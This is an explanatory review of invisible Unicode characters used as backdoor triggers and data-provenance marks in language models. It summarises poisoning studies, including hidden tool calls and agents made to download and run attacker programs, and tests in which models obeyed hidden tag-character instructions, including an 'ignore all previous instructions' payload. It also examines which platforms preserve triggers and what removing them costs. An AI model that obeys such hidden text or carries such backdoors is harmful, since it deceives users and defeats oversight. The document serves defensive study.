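- Second chunk: By ⟨E⟩ dawn the ⟨F⟩ streets had ⟨G⟩ turned to ⟨H⟩ mirrors.

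The prompt ends after "By ⟨E⟩". The test succeeds if the model's continuation contains F, G and H in that order, even if the visible words differ from the original. In the real documents, the groups are further apart, and a cycle of four groups takes about 32 words.

The fifth group, E, connects the two chunks. During training, it regularly comes just before the reply, so a model might learn only that F follows E and ignore A to D. The effective trigger could then be four characters long instead of twenty. The experiments did not test this by varying the cue.

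### The ranking test

The risk of error must be known before a mark can support an accusation. In the scheme, a trusted organisation draws $K$ marks at random for each author. The author picks one at random, publishes documents with it, and never uses the others. The organisation records the choice in advance, so the author cannot later switch to a mark that happens to support the accusation better.

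During an audit, a program puts each of the $K$ marks into the same documents and counts how many prompts produce that mark's reply. The author may claim that the model trained on the documents only if the published mark has a score above zero and ranks among the top $k$. For a model that never trained on them, the published mark is just one of $K$ random sequences, so

$$P(\text{false claim}) \le \frac{k}{K}$$

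Li and colleagues compared each published mark with 99 unused ones and counted a detection only when the published mark ranked first. This kept the false-positive rate to at most 1%. In practice, none of the more than 100,000 prompts with unused marks produced a matching reply.

For each unused mark, the program looked only for that mark's own reply, which the model had never encountered, so the result doesn't show whether the cue ever activates by accident. A model that added the reply it had learned to every answer would also have passed. To measure accidental activation, a researcher would have to look for the learned reply after prompts with no cue or the wrong cue.

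### How many documents the models needed

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each. Li and colleagues trained them with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small adapter. For a matrix $W$ in the model, training adjusts only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

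The rank $r$ sets how thin the adapter's two matrices are, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. These experiments use a rank of 12, so the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 98,304 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

The training sets normally contained 1,000 texts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced the complete reply when 30, 40 or 50 of the texts had a mark.

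| Texts | Model | 30 marked | 40 marked | 50 marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | LLaMA-2-7B | 46.2 | 75.3 | 81.5 |
| Poems | Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 87.5 | 90.3 |
| News | LLaMA-2-7B | 67.7 | 81.5 | 89.8 |
| News | Mistral-7B | 3.9 | 29.8 | 77.2 |

The rate stayed near zero for small numbers of documents, rose sharply past a threshold, and then levelled off. On blog posts, it rose sharply at about 40 documents for LLaMA and 60 for Mistral, and reached about 75% for both models by 70.

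The models saw the reply more often than the document count suggests. Marked blog posts in the 40-document set averaged about 377 words, so the second half of a typical post contained the reply about six times. Over 40 posts and three passes through the data, the models saw it roughly 700 times.

The marks use groups of four characters because single characters worked poorly in preliminary experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a shorter group as noise and may fail to connect the end of a longer one with the words before it. Chen and colleagues reported that one zero-width character at the end of a film review was enough, but their classifier only had to choose between two labels and may have responded to an unknown-word token. LLaMA and Mistral had to generate 12 particular characters in order, which is possible only if the tokenizer and the model keep the characters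 distinct.

### Share, number of marks and detection rate

The marked share of the training data did not predict the reply rate well. Li and colleagues kept the marked documents fixed and added unmarked ones, which reduced the marked share from as much as 6% to as little as 0.25%. For Mistral on news, for example, the reply rate was about 25% with 1,000 documents in total, 74% with 3,000 and 25% again with 9,000. The researchers attribute these swings to chance effects in small training runs. Variation this large could hide a moderate effect of dilution.

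In training sets of 5,000 texts, with each mark in its own group of documents, Mistral's reply rate rose from about 50–70% with one mark to over 85% with 50, so adding marks did not cause interference. The models may have learned a general tendency to continue invisible sequences, which would make each new mark easier to learn. However, 50 marks with 40 documents each take up 2,000 texts, or 40% of the training set. An attacker with a few dozen documents is closer to the case with one mark.

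GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, appears only in this part of the work. Because of its size, it was trained on 100 documents per mark, or 5,000 marked documents at 50 marks. Its reply rate was lower with few marks but rose steadily as the number of marks grew.

The headline detection rate of 96.7% comes from a small test. Li and colleagues tried five marks in each of six combinations of model and text collection, and the ranking test evidently found 29 of the 30. One more miss would have lowered the rate to 93.3%. The missed mark, in Mistral trained on news, produced no replies.

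This miss also exposes a weakness in the paper's estimates of how often an audit would fail. If each prompt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that $X$ prompts all fail is

$$(1-p)^X$$

For Mistral on news with 40 marked documents, $p$ was 0.298. With about 160 prompts, the formula gives a miss probability of around 10⁻²⁵, yet one mark in five failed. The prompts were not independent, because a model tends to learn a given mark well or hardly at all, a difference that is lost in the average. The paper also states that 30 marked documents bring the miss probability below 1% in every setting, but for Mistral on blog posts $p$ was only 0.060, and the same formula gives 0.94³⁰, or about 16%.

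### A backdoor's structure with a harmless payload

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify models and their training data, groups invisible cue-and-reply marks with watermarks that owners put into a model by fine-tuning. In both, a trigger produces a recognisable response after training. According to the survey, researchers have called such mechanisms both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking".

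The invisible marks differ from a malicious backdoor in what the model has to learn, as well as in their purpose. A language model learns to predict the next token, so it can learn the reply as the text that comes next in the marked documents. A malicious backdoor has to change how the model performs a task, such as by making it approve a hateful post that it would otherwise reject. Learning to repeat 12 characters does not show that the same number of documents would teach such a change.

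A backdoor also has to work in new text, but Li and colleagues built their prompts from the marked documents. The visible words in a prompt could help the model recall the characters that followed them in training. This is a particular problem for the test with 50 marks, where each mark belonged to its own set of texts, so the model could use either the words or the cue to produce the right reply. Putting the same cue into an unfamiliar article would show whether the cue alone is enough.

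The results apply to adapter fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not test pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. They expect that pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and some forms of full fine-tuning could weaken the signal. They also assume that nobody deliberately removes the marks before training.

### About 250 documents for a visible trigger

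The best evidence on pretraining concerns visible triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training data grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the researchers used about 20 tokens per parameter at every size. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and twice that amount.

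Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the models produce similar gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

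With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the largest model was still vulnerable even though its poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the fine-tuning data. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. In similar experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

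Other training conditions did affect the attack. A lower learning rate, which makes the model change less with each step, increased the number of poisoned examples needed. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. The pretraining backdoors in these experiments did not survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant.

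### What the number means for invisible triggers

This result does not depend on whether a person can see the trigger. If the tokenizer keeps the invisible characters, a small number of documents with an invisible trigger might still affect the model, even when the clean dataset is large.

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to invisible triggers, however. Such a trigger may consist of byte tokens that also occur in ordinary punctuation, and cleaning before training or the tokenizer itself may remove it. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn and detect, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors. Li and colleagues report roughly similar numbers, tens of documents, in their fine-tuning experiments, but for a different task with many repetitions per document.

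Later work on visible triggers shows that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour being taught. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make hidden tool calls. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 such examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the combined training set. Success became common at about 1,000.

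In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models that later became command-line agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a string of ten small Japanese full stops, which is visible but as unusual in normal text as a sequence of zero-width characters.

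The poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, or about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Even so, the rare string worked on only 10.5% of test prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. In the same test, an ordinary file path containing a company's name worked on 92.7% of prompts. A rare trigger is therefore not necessarily effective, and these results give no reason to expect an invisible string to work better.

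Hu and colleagues found that both kinds of trigger worked better in larger models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the same tendency for adapters, where a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. Li and colleagues had assumed the opposite when they gave GPT-OSS-20B more documents per mark. Because they changed the model and the number of documents together, their results can't isolate the effect of size.

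Clean data may even help a model learn a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an attack meant to make Qwen3-8B answer in German when the user's name is Michael. Training on the poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but adding clean examples did. In a combined set of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and returned to zero when all of them were. The number and share of poisoned examples don't fully predict whether a backdoor will work, because clean examples can also teach a model when the behaviour should not appear.

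### Do unpoisoned models already read invisible text?

A model may also respond to invisible characters that nobody trained it to recognise. *Reverse CAPTCHA* tested this with 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. One version encoded each character of the instruction as eight zero-width characters, so the 12-character "Reply VIOLET" took 96. The other version used one invisible tag character for each character of the instruction.

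The prompts gave the models different amounts of help:

- no hint that hidden text was present
- a hint that named the invisible code points
- full instructions for decoding them
- full instructions, with a hidden message that told the model to ignore all previous instructions

The test also compared models with and without a tool for running Python code. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over both encodings and all four levels of help. The 8,308 graded outputs include control questions without hidden text.

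| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Without tools or hints, no model complied in more than 1.1% of cases. With tools alone, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. Models complied at high rates only when they had both a tool and a hint. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed the tag-character messages every time, while GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width messages and almost none of the tag-character ones.

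The models could therefore decode invisible text under favourable conditions but rarely did so unprompted. Tool access makes decoding much easier because the model can write a short program to convert the characters. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email normally can't add decoding instructions to the system prompt, so the highest rates overstate the risk from such an attacker. The five models also predate the current generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

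In the paper, Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6% when prompts included a command to ignore all previous instructions. But that command always came with full decoding instructions, while the 43.7% also includes prompts with partial hints or none, so the increase may come from the hints. Claude Opus 4's compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% despite the extra help, which is stronger evidence that the command's wording reduced compliance.

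### When a trigger is also an instruction

These results blur the distinction between a backdoor trigger and a prompt injection. A long invisible sequence can encode a message, so a model might respond to it because of poisoning, because it can read the message, or for both reasons. The distinction is still clear for a lone zero-width space, which has no message to decode.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on poisoned film reviews containing invisible tag characters that spell "positive", and it then labels new reviews positive when they contain this sequence. It may have memorised the sequence as an arbitrary pattern, or it may have learned to decode tag characters and follow the text they spell. A researcher could test the second explanation by hiding "negative" in tag characters in a positive review. If the label changed to negative, the model would be decoding the text, and an attacker could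 give it instructions that never appeared in the training data.

An unpoisoned model is a necessary comparison, but it should have the same tools and system prompt as the poisoned one. Otherwise, a hint in the prompt could look like the effect of poisoning. Even if the unpoisoned model fails to respond, the kind of attack remains unclear, because fine-tuning might supply the decoding rule that the hints provided in *Reverse CAPTCHA*. *Invisible Safety Threat* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with hidden text can defeat a model's safety measures.

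## Do invisible characters survive display, copying and publishing on different platforms?

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the altered text directly to the program that trained or ran the model. A real attacker usually has to send it through websites, files and forms that other people control. The trigger has to survive twice, first on its way into the training data and again, perhaps months later, on its way into the finished model's input. If software removes it before training, the model never learns the backdoor, while removing it only from later inputs leaves the backdoor in the model but inactive.

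The two routes can be very different. In the toy attack, the company might collect its film reviews by downloading web pages, then use the trained classifier on reviews that customers enter in a form. The attacker needs both routes to deliver the same character to the tokenizer.

### Where a character can get lost

An English keyboard has no key for the zero-width space, so an attacker normally inserts it with a program or copies it from elsewhere. Anyone who retypes the text leaves it out. Ordinary typing produces some other invisible characters. Persian keyboard layouts include the zero-width non-joiner, and an emoji keyboard adds joiners and variation selectors as part of the emoji.

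When someone copies text from a web page or a word processor, the program usually puts several versions on the clipboard, such as plain text and formatted HTML, and the receiving program chooses one. "Paste as plain text" discards fonts and colours, but it normally keeps invisible characters because they are part of the text, not its formatting. The versions can also differ, so the same copied sentence may contain a zero-width space when pasted into one application but not another.

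A browser sends the text in a web form to the server, including invisible characters, unless a script on the page changes it first. The server may then remove spaces from the ends, reject certain characters or cut the text to a maximum length. With a limit of 17 characters, the length of "The plot is dull.", the server would keep a zero-width space after "plot" and drop the full stop. It would remove a zero-width space at the very end, with no visible change. Chen and colleagues got their most consistent results with a trigger in the last word of a review, the part a length limit removes first.

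An older character set in MySQL, a widely used database system, stores at most three bytes per character, so it can hold a zero-width space but not a tag character, which takes four. Depending on the configuration, MySQL either rejects text containing a tag character or cuts the text off just before it.

Converting a file can delete an invisible character or make it visible. Windows-1252, an older encoding for Western European languages, has no code for the zero-width space, so a program that saves text in this encoding has to drop the character or substitute something else, often a question mark. If a program opens a UTF-8 file as if it were Windows-1252, it reads the three bytes of the zero-width space as three visible characters and displays, for example, "plotâ€‹ is dull". If someone saves the file in this state, the visible characters replace the hidden one.

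Printouts and screenshots lose every invisible character because they record only what was drawn, so OCR software can't recover those characters.

### Hidden, marked or deleted

Text looks the same on screen whether a platform hides an invisible character or deletes it, but hiding leaves the trigger intact and deleting removes it. The table also covers two other outcomes.

| What the software does | What a person sees | What the next program receives |
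|---|---|---|
| Hides the character | Nothing | The original character |
| Shows it as a box, code or highlight | A mark | The original character |
| Replaces it with an escape code | Nothing if a program converts the code back, otherwise the code | The character or the code |
| Deletes it, for example on pasting | Nothing | Nothing |

An escape code represents a character using ordinary visible ones. In a web page, for example, `&#8203;` stands for the zero-width space. Browsers convert the code to the character itself before they display the page.

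When an editor marks an invisible character with a box or highlight, the mark usually changes only the display. If a reviewer notices the mark but does not delete the character, the file still contains the trigger.

### Tests with 130 invisible characters

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic tests of these routes, because an invisible mark is useless to an author if it disappears before anyone trains on the document. They used the same 130 characters they used in their tokenizer test, so the results don't cover variation selectors. The table shows how many characters they recovered.

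| Route | Recovered out of 130 | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| PDF, extraction with a script | 20 | |
| PDF, copied from Evince | 20 | |
| PDF, copied from Gmail's viewer | 20 | |
| PDF, copied from Chrome | 19 | |
| PDF, copied from Acrobat | 6 | |
| PDF, copied from Firefox | 0 | |
| Git | 130 | |
| Reddit | 130 | All 130 escaped or converted in the page source |
| LinkedIn | 130 | 105 escaped or converted in the page source |
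| Wikipedia | 130 | Unchanged in the page source |
| DeepSeek, text in the chat | 130 | |
| DeepSeek, text file | 130 | |
| Le Chat, text in the chat | 130 | |
| Le Chat, text file | 0 | All 130 came back as escape codes |
| ChatGPT, text in the chat | 32 | |
| ChatGPT, text file | 33 | |

The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 and refers to a 2025 ranking of popular chatbots. The tests therefore probably date from 2025 or early 2026. Companies can change a website or chat interface without announcing it, so the counts may no longer be accurate.

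#### Why PDFs lose so many

A PDF file mainly records which glyphs to draw and where to put them. It can also include a table that links glyphs to Unicode characters, and a viewer uses this table when someone copies text. If the font has no glyph for an invisible character, the program that creates the PDF may omit the character, so a viewer can't copy it. Li and colleagues found that whether invisible characters could be recovered depended on both the font and the viewer.

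The extraction script, Evince and Gmail's viewer all recovered 20 characters. This suggests that the other 110 were lost when the PDF was created, or at least had no usable link to a Unicode character. The lower counts for Acrobat and Firefox must come from how these viewers copy text. Two people who copy the same sentence from the same PDF in different viewers could therefore get different strings, although both see the same words.

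The script result matters most for a data poisoner, because companies that build training sets extract text from PDFs automatically. The viewer results matter more for whether the characters reach a deployed model when a user copies a passage from a document and asks an assistant about it.

#### Websites and their page source

All four sites preserved every character, so ordinary web publishing is much more reliable than PDF. The escape codes in Reddit and LinkedIn page source make little difference to someone who copies from the displayed page.

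A program that collects training data gets the original character if it interprets the HTML as a browser does, but a cruder program might delete only the tags and leave the escape codes in place. A film review would then contain the seven visible characters `&#8203;` where the attacker had put one zero-width space. A classifier could still learn this code as a trigger, but a real zero-width space in a later review would produce different tokens and probably not activate the backdoor.

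#### What the chat results measure

For the chat test, Li and colleagues placed the characters between the letters "A" and "B" and asked each chatbot to repeat the text exactly. They used the free public websites, which they assumed filter more strictly than the companies' APIs, through which other programs use a model, but they did not repeat the full test through an API.

They attribute ChatGPT's low count to filtering. But the test can't show where the filtering happened, because the characters had to pass through the interface, the tokenizer, the model and the interface again. A filter on the answers would lower the count without protecting the model from a trigger in the input.

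The model may also have made copying errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues describe informally asking ChatGPT to repeat "Hello, world!" with four invisible characters in it. The example reply contained only three, including a zero-width joiner after "Hello" where the original had none. A filter might explain a missing character, but it would not insert a new one, so the model probably miscopied the text.

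The 32 characters that came back almost certainly reached the model, but some of the other 98 may have reached it too. The results are therefore better evidence of which characters could get into ChatGPT at the time than of which could not.

Le Chat handled text in the chat differently from text in a file. With the file, its reply contained escape codes instead of the invisible characters. If the software that reads files inserted these codes, the model would have received visible letters and digits, and a backdoor tied to the original character would probably have stayed inactive. The same document could then trigger a backdoor when a user pastes it but not when the user uploads it.

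#### Corpus cleaning

Li and colleagues also reconstructed six published pipelines for cleaning large training collections. Five removed none of the 130 characters, and the pipeline for the Pile, an open collection of English text, removed seven.

Some pipelines may still lower a document's quality score because of its invisible characters and exclude it, in which case the attacker loses the whole poisoned example. The large AI companies do not publish their exact cleaning procedures, so the six results cannot show what happens to text those companies collect.

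### Code editors and hosting sites

Makers of programming tools have done more than most to reveal hidden characters. They started with direction controls, after researchers publicised the danger to source code in 2021. GitHub, where programmers store and publish code, added a warning to files that contain these controls. According to GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), programmers who use the characters intentionally and correctly can ignore the warning.

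Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, began to display direction controls by default in the same month, as its developers explain in *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021). The next version also highlighted all "uncommon invisible characters" in source code, along with letters that readers could confuse with ASCII characters. The developers caution in *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) that the feature does not detect every attack of this kind. Users can turn the highlighting off.

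For unfamiliar code, the developers recommend Restricted Mode, in which the editor highlights every non-ASCII character. This works well for English text with few such characters, but in a file of Persian reviews it would highlight nearly every letter, so a misplaced joiner would not stand out.

To reduce false alarms, Visual Studio Code (2022) stopped highlighting invisible characters in its normal mode when the surrounding text is visibly in a non-ASCII script. This avoids marking every legitimate joiner in Persian or Hindi, but a reviewer could miss one that an attacker had added. The exception would not hide a zero-width space in an English film review, because the letters around it are all ASCII.

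In May 2025, GitHub introduced a warning about hidden Unicode text in general (GitHub, 2025). GitHub explains that software, especially AI, may interpret such text differently from how it looks on the page. It does not remove the characters, but advises users to open the file in an editor that shows them and check that each one is necessary. Checking every character is practical for a short program, but much harder for a dataset with thousands of reviews and many emoji.

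Many websites embed a ready-made editor, so what a reviewer sees can depend on which editor the site uses and its version. In Ace Editor's *Hidden unicode characters (Trojan Source)*, written after the publicity in 2021, a user reported that the editor showed no sign of hidden direction controls. The user was mainly concerned about code that people copy from the internet or receive from someone else. A reply suggested marking the characters with red dots, and version 1.15.0 included a fix. CodeMirror already highlighted some non-printing characters, and CodeMirror's *Release 5.48.0* added four more, including the annotation characters. Websites that have not updated their copy of either editor still have the old behaviour.

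The Unicode Consortium has tried to make these displays more consistent. Its draft *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2023) includes one set of suggestions for displaying joiners and variation selectors and another for direction controls. It also proposes levels for a "Show Hidden" mode, so that users could choose how much to reveal.

A reviewer can see that an editor has marked a control character and still misunderstand its effect. The Unicode Consortium gives an example in the programming language Ada, where a comment contains the control code U+0085 followed by the words "return null". An editor that doesn't treat U+0085 as a line break shows a small symbol and keeps everything on one line, so a reviewer would think that "return null" is part of the comment, which the compiler should ignore. In Ada 2005, however, U+0085 ends the line, and the program executes those words.

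Someone who finds an odd symbol in a film review might similarly take it for a conversion error, especially if the dataset contains many real ones. People who check training data may not use a code editor. They often work on a labelling web page or in a spreadsheet, where none of the 130 test characters showed. A word processor can mark spaces and paragraph ends, but this view is mainly for layout and may not show every invisible character.

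### How an attacker can lose the trigger

An attacker who knows the whole route the text will take can test before publishing whether the invisible characters survive it. Attackers often can't do this, because they don't know which company will collect the data or because that company's cleaning program is private.

A long trigger is less likely to occur by accident, but it also has more parts that can go missing. Suppose a filter lets through 32 of 130 characters, the same number that ChatGPT returned. A single character chosen at random would have a 25% chance of passing. If the trigger consisted of four different characters chosen at random, the chance that all four would pass is

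$$\frac{32}{130}\cdot\frac{31}{129}\cdot\frac{30}{128}\cdot\frac{29}{127} \approx 0.3\%$$

A trigger that repeats one invisible character four times would normally pass intact through a filter that accepts that character. But software that limits repeated characters might shorten it. The model might still respond to the shortened trigger if it had learned to react to anything unusual rather than to the full sequence.

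The attacker also risks platforms changing between poisoning and use. If a chat service added a filter for the trigger character after training ended, the attacker couldn't teach the model a different one.

Such a filter blocks only one route to the backdoor. If the company offers the same model through an API without the filter, or lets users upload files that a different program reads, the trigger may work again. A developer who tests only the public website could conclude that the model is safe when the website has just deleted the test characters before they reached it.

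### How an investigator can lose the evidence

The same losses can destroy evidence of a backdoor. Suppose the toy classifier labels a scathing film review "positive", and an employee copies the review into an email to the engineers. If the email program deletes the zero-width space, the engineers will test the review without its trigger and get the correct label. They may then dismiss the original result as a random error.

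A screenshot would preserve only the visible words, and copying from a PDF might lose the trigger, depending on the viewer. The employee should send the original file, ideally in a compressed archive so that no program along the way converts the text. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from all the bytes of a file, lets the engineers confirm that they received an exact copy.

If the text came through a form or a chat, there may be no original file. The best evidence is then a record of both the bytes the server received and the string that went into the tokenizer. Comparing them would show whether the application removed or changed anything. An investigator who had only the server's bytes might blame a character that never reached the model, and one who had only the tokenizer's input couldn't tell whether a missing character had ever been in the user's text.

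Logs often store unusual characters as escape codes, which makes them visible. But a log may not distinguish a real zero-width space from an escape code that a user typed out. The two produce different tokens, so an investigator who enters the wrong one into the model may fail to reproduce the problem.

The repeat test should also submit the text the same way as the original. If a review came from an uploaded file, the investigator should upload it again as a file, because pasting it into the chat may change which characters reach the model. If the model behaves normally in the repeat test, the investigator still has to check that the suspected trigger was in the text it received.

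Finding an invisible character does not prove an attack. Web designers sometimes put zero-width spaces into long words or addresses so that browsers can break them across lines, and readers who copy the text may copy the characters too. An investigator who finds one in a misclassified review should check other text from the same website for it before concluding that someone planted it.

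## Can these characters be removed from text, and at what cost?

A program can delete every default-ignorable character with one line of code. This removes any trigger made only of such characters, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it would also remove their invisible marks. But Persian spelling, many emoji and several other kinds of text need some of these characters. Whether a filter can safely delete a character depends on how often it occurs in innocent text.

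### How common the characters are in ordinary text

The best measurements of ordinary use are for the zero-width non-joiner in Persian. It separates parts of a word whose letters would otherwise connect, as in *mi-ravam* ("I go"), where the hyphen marks its place. *H-NET++* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2025) found at least one non-joiner in 89.2% of 2.32 million Persian documents. About 45% of the non-joiners were in compound words, 29% in verb forms and 15% before plural endings.

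Most of that collection is formal writing. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) reports a lower figure, 38%, for a collection of written responses in Dari, the variety of Persian spoken in Afghanistan.

*H-NET++* also gives a "ZWNJ%" for each genre, from 3.2 on Twitter to 16.8 in poetry, without defining it. This can't be the share of documents, because no genre comes near the overall 89.2%. If it is the share of words that contain the character, and each word is an independent case, the chance of finding at least one in a 20-word tweet is

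$$1-(1-0.032)^{20} \approx 48\%$$

Persian writers use the non-joiner inconsistently. *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* (Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi, 2020) reports that only a few people follow the official rules, even in formal text. Many type a space or nothing instead. Others insert a non-joiner by accident, because on many phone keyboards its key is next to the space bar. Software also inserts non-joiners. *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* (2024) describes a cleaning step that replaces spaces with non-joiners wherever the spelling requires them. An oddly placed non-joiner in Persian text is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

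Comparable counts seem to be lacking for other invisible characters. Soft hyphens enter text from publishing software that prepares words for line breaks. Byte order marks can end up in the middle of a text when a program joins several files, as Ecma International's *ECMAScript® 2024 Language Specification* (2024) notes. Marketing emails often contain long runs of invisible characters after the opening line, which keep the inbox preview from showing the text that follows. Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) reports a steady rise of soft hyphens and word joiners in email as a possible sign of new attack methods, but notes that the characters are not malicious in themselves.

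Tag characters are much rarer. Microsoft (2026) searched email for them to find hidden instructions aimed at AI assistants. The first version of the search kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. After Microsoft excluded those emoji, most of the remaining hits came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing such text.

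### When ordinary text sets off the backdoor

Suppose the toy attacker had chosen the zero-width non-joiner, and the company later used its English classifier on Persian reviews too. If those reviews resembled the documents in *H-NET++*, about 89% would contain the trigger. At the Dari rate, 38% would. If the backdoor also worked in Persian text, the classifier would label nearly every complaint from Iran "positive", and the company would soon notice.

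If the training data were Persian too, the attack would probably fail earlier. In a set of 1,000 clean reviews, half of them negative, about 446 negative reviews would contain a non-joiner and have the correct label. The attacker's 30 copies would bring the number of negatively worded reviews with a non-joiner to 476. Only 6% of these would be labeled "positive", so training would do little to link the character to that label.

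Accidental activation is mainly a risk when the trigger character is rare in the training data but common in the text the model later receives. An attacker can avoid accidental activation by using a tag character or an unusual sequence, but these are also the easiest to remove without harming anyone's text.

### What deletion does to a word, a conjunct and a family

The next table shows three pieces of text before and after a program deletes every default-ignorable character. The Devanagari example comes from a display test by KDE, a free-software project.

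| Text | Stored code points | After deletion | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian *mi-ravam*, "I go" | U+0645 U+06CC **U+200C** U+0631 U+0648 U+0645 | U+0645 U+06CC U+0631 U+0648 U+0645 | The prefix *mi* connects to the verb |
| Devanagari ka and ssa, kept apart | U+0915 U+094D **U+200C** U+0937 | U+0915 U+094D U+0937 | The two consonants can merge into one shape |
| Family emoji: man, woman, girl | U+1F468 **U+200D** U+1F469 **U+200D** U+1F467 | U+1F468 U+1F469 U+1F467 | Three separate people |

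The Persian word remains recognisable, partly because readers often see this spelling in informal text. The effect is worse over a whole page. Doostmohammadi and colleagues note that missing non-joiners cause letters to connect and make the text difficult to read.

KDE's test also includes the conjunct with a zero-width joiner instead of the non-joiner, which produces the half-form of ka. Deleting either character leaves the same three code points as the plain conjunct. A Hindi reader can still read the word, but a textbook comparing the three forms would show the same form three times. In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" needs a joiner, so deleting it misspells the country's name.

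Flag emoji lose more information than family emoji when invisible characters are removed. The flag of Wales is a black flag (U+1F3F4) followed by tag characters that spell "gbwls" and a closing tag. Without the tags, the flags of Wales, Scotland and England all become the same black flag.

Deletion can also harm a model's performance. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama corrupted the non-joiners in Persian test text and found that models with conventional tokenizers failed badly beyond a corruption level of 20%. Their own byte-level model stayed above 50% accuracy at a level of 40%. But these models were trained on intact text. If a developer deletes the non-joiners from both the training data and later inputs, this mismatch between training and input doesn't arise.

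That makes complete deletion reasonable for some tasks. *NAZM* (2025), a study of similarities between Persian poems, removed all non-joiners and other invisible characters so that spelling differences didn't distort the comparison. The Dari study recommends replacing each non-joiner with a space before tokenization, because some tokenizers don't support the character and split words incorrectly. Neither method would suit a chatbot that has to write correct Persian.

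Whichever cleaning a developer chooses, the program must apply it to both the text and everything it compares with the text. In the Dari study, a mismatch between the Arabic and Persian forms of two letters, which look alike but have different code points, left six columns of labels filled with zeros. The program recorded no closures of schools or other education, although 442 of the responses mentioned them. A filter that removed non-joiners from the reviews but not from a list of search terms could cause the same silent failure.

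### Deleting the characters and putting them back

Some of the damage is reversible, because the correct place for a Persian non-joiner depends largely on the visible letters. Doostmohammadi and colleagues removed all spaces and non-joiners from Persian text and trained a BERT model to restore them. They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of inserted characters that were correct with the share of required characters that the model restored, and has a maximum of 1.

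The model scored 0.93 at restoring non-joiners in carefully edited text. On 500 deliberately difficult sentences from Twitter, news sites and forums, it scored 0.80. The writers' own non-joiners scored only 0.57 against the corrected version, so the restored text was closer to standard spelling than the original. An older correction tool, Parsivar, scored 0.24 on the same sentences, which was worse than leaving them unchanged.

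This method would work as a defence, although nobody designed it as one. It restores non-joiners based only on the letters, so a trigger hidden between them would not return. However, a developer would need such a model for every affected language, and every mistake the model made would change the writer's spelling.

### Four ways to treat an invisible character

| Policy | Harm to ordinary text | What can still reach the model |
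|---|---|---|
| Delete all default-ignorable characters | Damages Persian, some Indic and Sinhala spellings, and many emoji | Control codes such as BEL, which need a separate rule |
| Keep them only in valid contexts | Small, if the rules cover the script | A trigger in a permitted position |
| Replace them with a visible symbol | Puts symbols into correct words and emoji | The symbol, which can serve as a trigger itself |
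| Flag the text for review | None to the text, but it takes people's time | The original characters, until someone removes them |

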